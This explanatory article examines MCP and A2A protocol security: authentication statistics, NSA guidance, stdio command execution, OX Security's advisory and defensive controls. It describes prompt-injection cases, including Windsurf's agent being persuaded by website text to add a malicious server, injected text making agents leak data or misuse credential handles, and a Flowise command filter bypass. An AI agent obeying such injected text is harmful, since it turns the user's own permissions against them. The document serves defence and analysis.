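In Agent2Agent (A2A), the foundation's protocol for communication between agents, an agent's operator publishes a file called an Agent Card, usually at a standard address on the operator's domain. The card lists the agent's name, provider, skills and web address, and states how callers must authenticate, for instance with an API key, OAuth or a digital certificate. MCP sets out the steps for obtaining a token, but A2A leaves callers to get their credentials by some other means. The caller sends its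 credentials with each request, and the receiving agent decides what to allow. Operators can sign their cards so that others can detect tampering, but a signature can't show that an agent is honest or good at the skills it lists. A card's text can also contain a prompt injection, which could affect a model that reads the card when choosing an agent.

### What a valid token doesn't show

A token shows only that someone granted a client certain permissions, which is why the email server in the calendar example couldn't check whether the user had approved the message. Better token checks wouldn't have stopped the GitHub demonstration either, because the agent had every permission it needed.

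Users usually give OAuth consent once, at the start, and an agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards. Dissanayaka described the agent as borrowing the user's authority for a narrow purpose, and argued that some other layer has to check whether each action still serves that purpose. The problem is clearest when an agent asks for more permissions partway through a task. OAuth can establish that the user approved the request but, according to Dissanayaka, not that the agent should have made it.

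Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that Jaiswal described, administrators decide which servers employees can use, and employees no longer see a separate OAuth prompt for each one. This should reduce careless approvals of unknown servers, but it also means that an agent may use an employee's account without the employee ever having been asked for permission.

### How many servers use OAuth

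The most familiar figure comes from Astrix Security, which reported in October 2025 that 8.5% of the MCP servers it studied used OAuth. Astrix collected the README files, which explain how to install and use a program, from 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to identify each server's credentials. About 53% used API keys or personal access tokens, which tend to stay valid for a long time, and the model couldn't classify another 26.4%. The study didn't examine running servers, and many of the programs were probably meant to run on people's own computers, where MCP's OAuth rules don't apply.

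Zhou and colleagues' May 2026 paper is a better guide to servers on the internet. They found 7,973 live servers, of which 30.45% used OAuth, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys and 40.55% had no authentication. A separate survey by Bloomberry found that 38.7% had none, according to Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*. Zhou and colleagues counted different things from the Astrix study, so the difference between their OAuth figures doesn't show that OAuth use more than tripled.

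Other counts vary widely. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported that 380 of the 414 servers audited in July 2026 lacked OAuth, which would put its use at about 8%. Servers that require a token are harder to audit from outside, so the sample may overrepresent open servers. Sohail, by contrast, found that 63 of 76 reachable servers required credentials. But 53 of them were on Smithery, a hosting platform that puts its own OAuth check in front of every server. Only half of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere required credentials. Developers often seem to use whatever access control their hosting company provides.

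An open server isn't always a mistake. Most of those that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

Servers with OAuth had flaws too. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Flaws in Dynamic Client Registration affected 96.6%, but the researchers tested only servers that supported this kind of registration, so that percentage doesn't describe OAuth servers in general. Of the servers tested, 85.7% had weaknesses in PKCE or in what their consent pages showed the user, and switching to metadata documents won't fix those.

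## What is left to those who build and run the software

In May 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect military and intelligence computer systems, published guidance for organizations that use MCP. According to the guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the protocol's security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". Two products can therefore both follow the specification while one is much safer than the other.

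The agency worked from the November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol, so some of its complaints are out of date. The table compares its main findings with the protocol's July 2026 list of changes.

| What the NSA found | What the July revision changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Many servers don't check who is calling, and MCP has no way to exchange permissions based on a person's role | Each request to a remote server names the tool in a header, which a gateway can check | Authorization is still optional |
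| An approved server can change what it does without the user approving it again | Nothing | Hosts have to detect changes themselves |
| MCP doesn't require tokens to expire, and thieves can reuse tokens and session IDs | Removed sessions and tied client credentials to one authorization server | No new rule on how long tokens last or how to revoke them |
| Many servers log little or nothing | A common way to trace a task across several programs | No duty to keep an audit log |
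| Some servers and tools run commands taken from unchecked input | Nothing | Developers have to check input and isolate programs |

The lack of renewed approval matters most for prompt injection, because it is what the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration exploited.

The NSA overstated one of its broader criticisms when it wrote that MCP reverses the usual pattern by having servers query clients. Only a few features, such as sampling, worked that way, and the July revision ended those separate requests.

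### How a program comes to run an attacker's commands

Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer. To start one, the host runs a command, usually a program's name and some settings, which it reads from a configuration file. The two programs then exchange messages through standard input and output, the basic text channels that an operating system gives every program. MCP calls this arrangement stdio. Nothing in it ensures that the command starts an MCP server, so the host would also run a command that deletes files.

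An attacker who can write the command can therefore do anything on the computer that the host has the rights to do. Attackers can also publish a server containing malicious code, or look for a legitimate server that passes text from a tool call directly to the system's command line. The NSA reported that some open-source agents had this flaw. The flaw is especially awkward in MCP because the model fills in the tool call, so the text could come from a stranger's calendar invitation.

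Attackers can exploit even the sign-in step. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server sends the client the address of the sign-in page, and a client that opens that address through the command line may run commands hidden in it. The MCP security guidance forbids clients from opening addresses this way.

Developer tools have had the same kind of flaw. MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers under development, accepted input without verifying it, so an attacker could send it crafted messages and run commands on the developer's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-49596 in the public CVE catalog of software vulnerabilities.

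The project's security guidance now describes a related danger in tools that use a local proxy, a helper program that starts servers on request. An attacker who gets a script running in the tool's web page can steal the token the page uses with the proxy, then use it to start a "server" of the attacker's choosing. The proxy handles this like any other request. The guidance recommends isolating whatever the proxy starts and requiring extra authorization for dangerous commands.

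### The dispute over OX Security's advisory

OX Security, which sells software for finding flaws in code, argued in April 2026 that many of these problems share one cause in MCP's design. Its researchers first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let people configure their own stdio server, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. They traced it to MCP's official development kits, the libraries that most developers use to build clients and servers. The function that starts a local server runs any command it receives. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the function returns an error, but only after running the command.

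The researchers then looked for applications that let outsiders reach this function. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that they ran commands on six live services and sent developers more than 30 reports. They also submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it. The advisory lists ten vulnerable products with CVE numbers (one number appears twice) and marks only three as patched.

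OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes four cases in detail:

- Letta, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections in its interface, but its servers also accepted stdio. The researchers altered a request to ask for stdio and ran commands on Letta's production servers.
- LangFlow, a tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who asked, so an attacker could configure a stdio server without logging in. The researchers found 915 copies open to the internet, although LangFlow's design assumes local use.
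- Flowise, which also builds agents, knew about the risk. It allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. The researchers got around this in one step, because one of the allowed programs has an option for running other commands.
- Windsurf, a code editor, let its agent edit the file that lists MCP servers. Hostile text from a website persuaded the agent to add an entry, and Windsurf ran it at once.

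OX called the Windsurf attack "zero-click", but the victim first has to visit the attacker's website and copy a prompt from it. Of the headline numbers, the 150 million downloads measure how widely people use the affected software, and the 200,000 servers are an upper estimate. OX found a little over 7,000 that were publicly accessible. Some coverage made the estimate sound firmer than it was. For example, bdtechtalks wrote of more than 200,000 public servers in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, where OX had written "up to".

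Anthropic did not accept that this was a flaw. It replied, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, that running the command is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". LangChain said that application developers are responsible for checking untrusted input. The team behind FastMCP, another popular library, said that stdio starts a program by design. According to the same post, whose author promotes his own gateway, Anthropic later changed its documentation to advise caution with stdio but did not change the code.

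Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains why the maintainers' development kits don't try to protect the client from a malicious local server. The user has started the server, so it can already run any code. The policy adds that stdio "is not a sandbox". This is true, but it doesn't address the Letta and LangFlow cases, where a third party chose what the client would start and neither the client nor the server had to be malicious to begin with.

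Most of the fault in OX's cases still lies with the applications. LangFlow gave strangers access, and Letta hid an option instead of disabling it. OX's own code samples label it "bad practice" to pass a user's text to the function. It is also hard to call this a flaw in the protocol, because the command runs before the client and server exchange any MCP messages. Three of OX's four proposed fixes would change the development kits, and the fourth would set standards for marketplaces.

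OX has a better case that the kits could have been safer. It suggested that they run only servers described in advance in a manifest, allow only approved commands, or make developers set a flag acknowledging the danger. Flowise's experience weakens both sides' arguments. Its developers did what Anthropic says developers should do, and it didn't work. But their defense was a list of approved commands, which OX also proposed for the kits, and they already knew about the danger a flag would have made them acknowledge. The manifest looks strongest because it could fix the program's settings in advance as well as its name. It would probably have stopped the attacks on Letta, LangFlow and Flowise, but people would find it harder to add their own servers.

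The project's security guidance requires a host that installs local servers with one click to show the full command and get the user's approval. This is useful on a desktop but does nothing for a web service like Letta, where the attacker is the user who approves the command.

### What removing sessions did to security

Under the November 2025 revision, a client and a remote server began with a handshake. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client sent with every later request. A company running several copies of a server had to route each client back to the same copy or give all copies shared storage. Since July, each request has carried everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy can answer. The release post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog presents this mainly as a way to make servers more reliable and easier to scale.

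The handles that servers now use to remember things between calls pass through the model. The maintainers found that this worked better than hidden session state because the model can carry a handle from one tool to another. But anything in the model's input is exposed to prompt injection, so an attacker can try to make the model reveal a handle or use a different one.

In September, Nik Kale, who builds agent systems that connect to companies' tools, argued in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers and endpoints, meaning the applications and machines at either end of a connection. He wrote that a handle an attacker plants or reads through prompt injection is a valid credential.

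The Model Context Protocol guidance says servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity, and recommends tying each handle to the user named in the verified token. If a server does this, someone who steals a handle can't use it from another account. But many servers have no authentication, so they have no user to tie the handle to. And if hostile text makes a user's own agent misuse that user's handle, the request still passes every check.

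Kale also gives the old protocol too much credit. Two months before the revision, the NSA had complained that MCP left developers to connect sessions to identities. Careful developers could use sessions to enforce rules, but they had to build that enforcement themselves.

His other examples concern features outside the core protocol. MCP Apps lets a server send a small web page for the host to display. If an attacker stores a malicious script through one of the server's tools, the script may run when another user opens the page. The host limits the damage by displaying the page in an isolated frame, but a fake login form inside a trusted assistant could still fool people. The Tasks extension lets a server work on a long job while the client checks back later. Kale wants servers to tie each task to a user's identity because there is no longer a connection to tie it to. This seems right, especially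 because clients can store task IDs and resume after a crash, so a stolen ID may stay useful for a long time.

The foundation presented the same revision as a security improvement. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026), Caitie McCaffrey, a Microsoft engineer and one of MCP's Core Maintainers, pointed to the issuer check on sign-in replies and to central control over which servers employees can use. She wrote that the issuer check closes an entire class of mix-up attacks, but this claim is too strong, because the check fails when the honest authorization server doesn't identify itself.

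The headers are a better argument for her side. Every request to a remote server now includes its method in a header, and a tool call also includes the tool's name, so a gateway can block a tool without reading the rest of the message. The Agentic AI Foundation says in a post that companies can therefore govern MCP like the rest of their infrastructure. Kale doesn't really dispute this, since he also wants gateways to inspect every call. The security company Akamai takes a position between the two. It says the revision ends session hijacking at the protocol level and stops unsolicited prompts from servers, but leaves developers to build the critical security boundaries.

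### The controls that remain

Much of this work is ordinary security practice. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts threats to MCP into twelve classes. Most of them, such as weak network isolation, missing rate limits, compromised suppliers and inadequate logs, would be familiar to anyone who has run a web service. Conventional controls work fairly well against these. They are less effective against a malicious instruction in a calendar invitation, although they can limit what happens after the model reads it.

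#### Gateways

The foundation hosts two gateways, agentgateway and Agent Router. Such gateways can check who is calling, restrict each agent to the tools it needs, and pin the tool descriptions that an administrator has approved, but only for traffic that passes through them. A local stdio server exchanges messages directly with the host, so those messages bypass a gateway elsewhere on the network.

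A gateway that decides from the headers alone also has to rely on the server to reject a request whose headers and body don't match. Like the email server in the calendar example, it can't determine who prompted a permitted call. An administrator can partly work around this with blunt rules. Allowing email only to colleagues would stop the assistant from sending the calendar to a stranger, but also from arranging a meeting with a customer.

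In May the NSA described MCP-aware security proxies as limited and still maturing. It also recommended a conventional outgoing proxy that permits connections only to listed addresses. Such a proxy can also block an attack during sign-in, in which a malicious MCP server gives a client an address inside the company's own network. If the client runs in a cloud data center, fetching that address may expose the company's cloud credentials. MCP has a working group on interceptors, which check messages on their way between client and server. Elsewhere, the project's documentation calls interceptors the primary enforcement point for security decisions while an agent is running.

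#### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files, networks and other programs a piece of software can reach. The foundation hosts one, OpenSandbox, and operating systems have similar features, such as AppContainer on Windows and SELinux on Linux. The NSA recommends isolating each tool and blocking each server's access to files and internal networks it doesn't need.

Agents that run code, such as goose, need a sandbox most. MCP's maintainers wrote in March that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted access to the command line leak data, whether that access comes through MCP or is part of the host. A sandbox would also have contained much of the damage in OX's cases, including Flowise, where the input filter failed.

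A sandbox would not have stopped the GitHub demonstration, because the agent used only the tools the user had given it. To prevent such a leak, the sandbox has to block access to either the data or any means of sending it out, and the user's task often needs both.

#### Registries

A registry lists servers so people can find them, and a company can use a private one to record which servers it has approved. The NSA suggests using the MCP Registry service to enroll servers for internal use, and keeping an inventory of versions, patches and known flaws. It also advises preferring maintained projects, because the developers of many popular servers have stopped updating them.

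Nine registries accepted OX's test submission, so a listing is weak evidence that a server is safe. OX still advises people to install only from official directories, which at least makes it harder to pass off a fake under a similar name. Approval also stops being reliable if the developer later changes the server, so a registry works best together with pinning. The scope of MCP's Security Interest Group includes how a server could prove what it is before a client uses it.

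A registry also cannot list servers that nobody has reported to it. The NSA therefore recommends that companies regularly scan their networks for unauthorized servers and servers that do not require a login. Kale cites a scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet in late April.

#### Audit logs

The NSA wants organizations to log every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the result. The July revision describes how programs can pass a shared trace identifier with each request. With that identifier, an investigator in the calendar example could match the host's records with those of both servers and any gateway.

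A hash of a server's response can later confirm that a given text matches it, but can't reveal what the response said. To let investigators find a planted instruction, the logs must hold the full response, which may contain the private data the company was trying to protect. The logs then need as much protection as the system the data came from. They also come too late to stop the first theft, unless software monitors them as they arrive and has the power to halt the agent.
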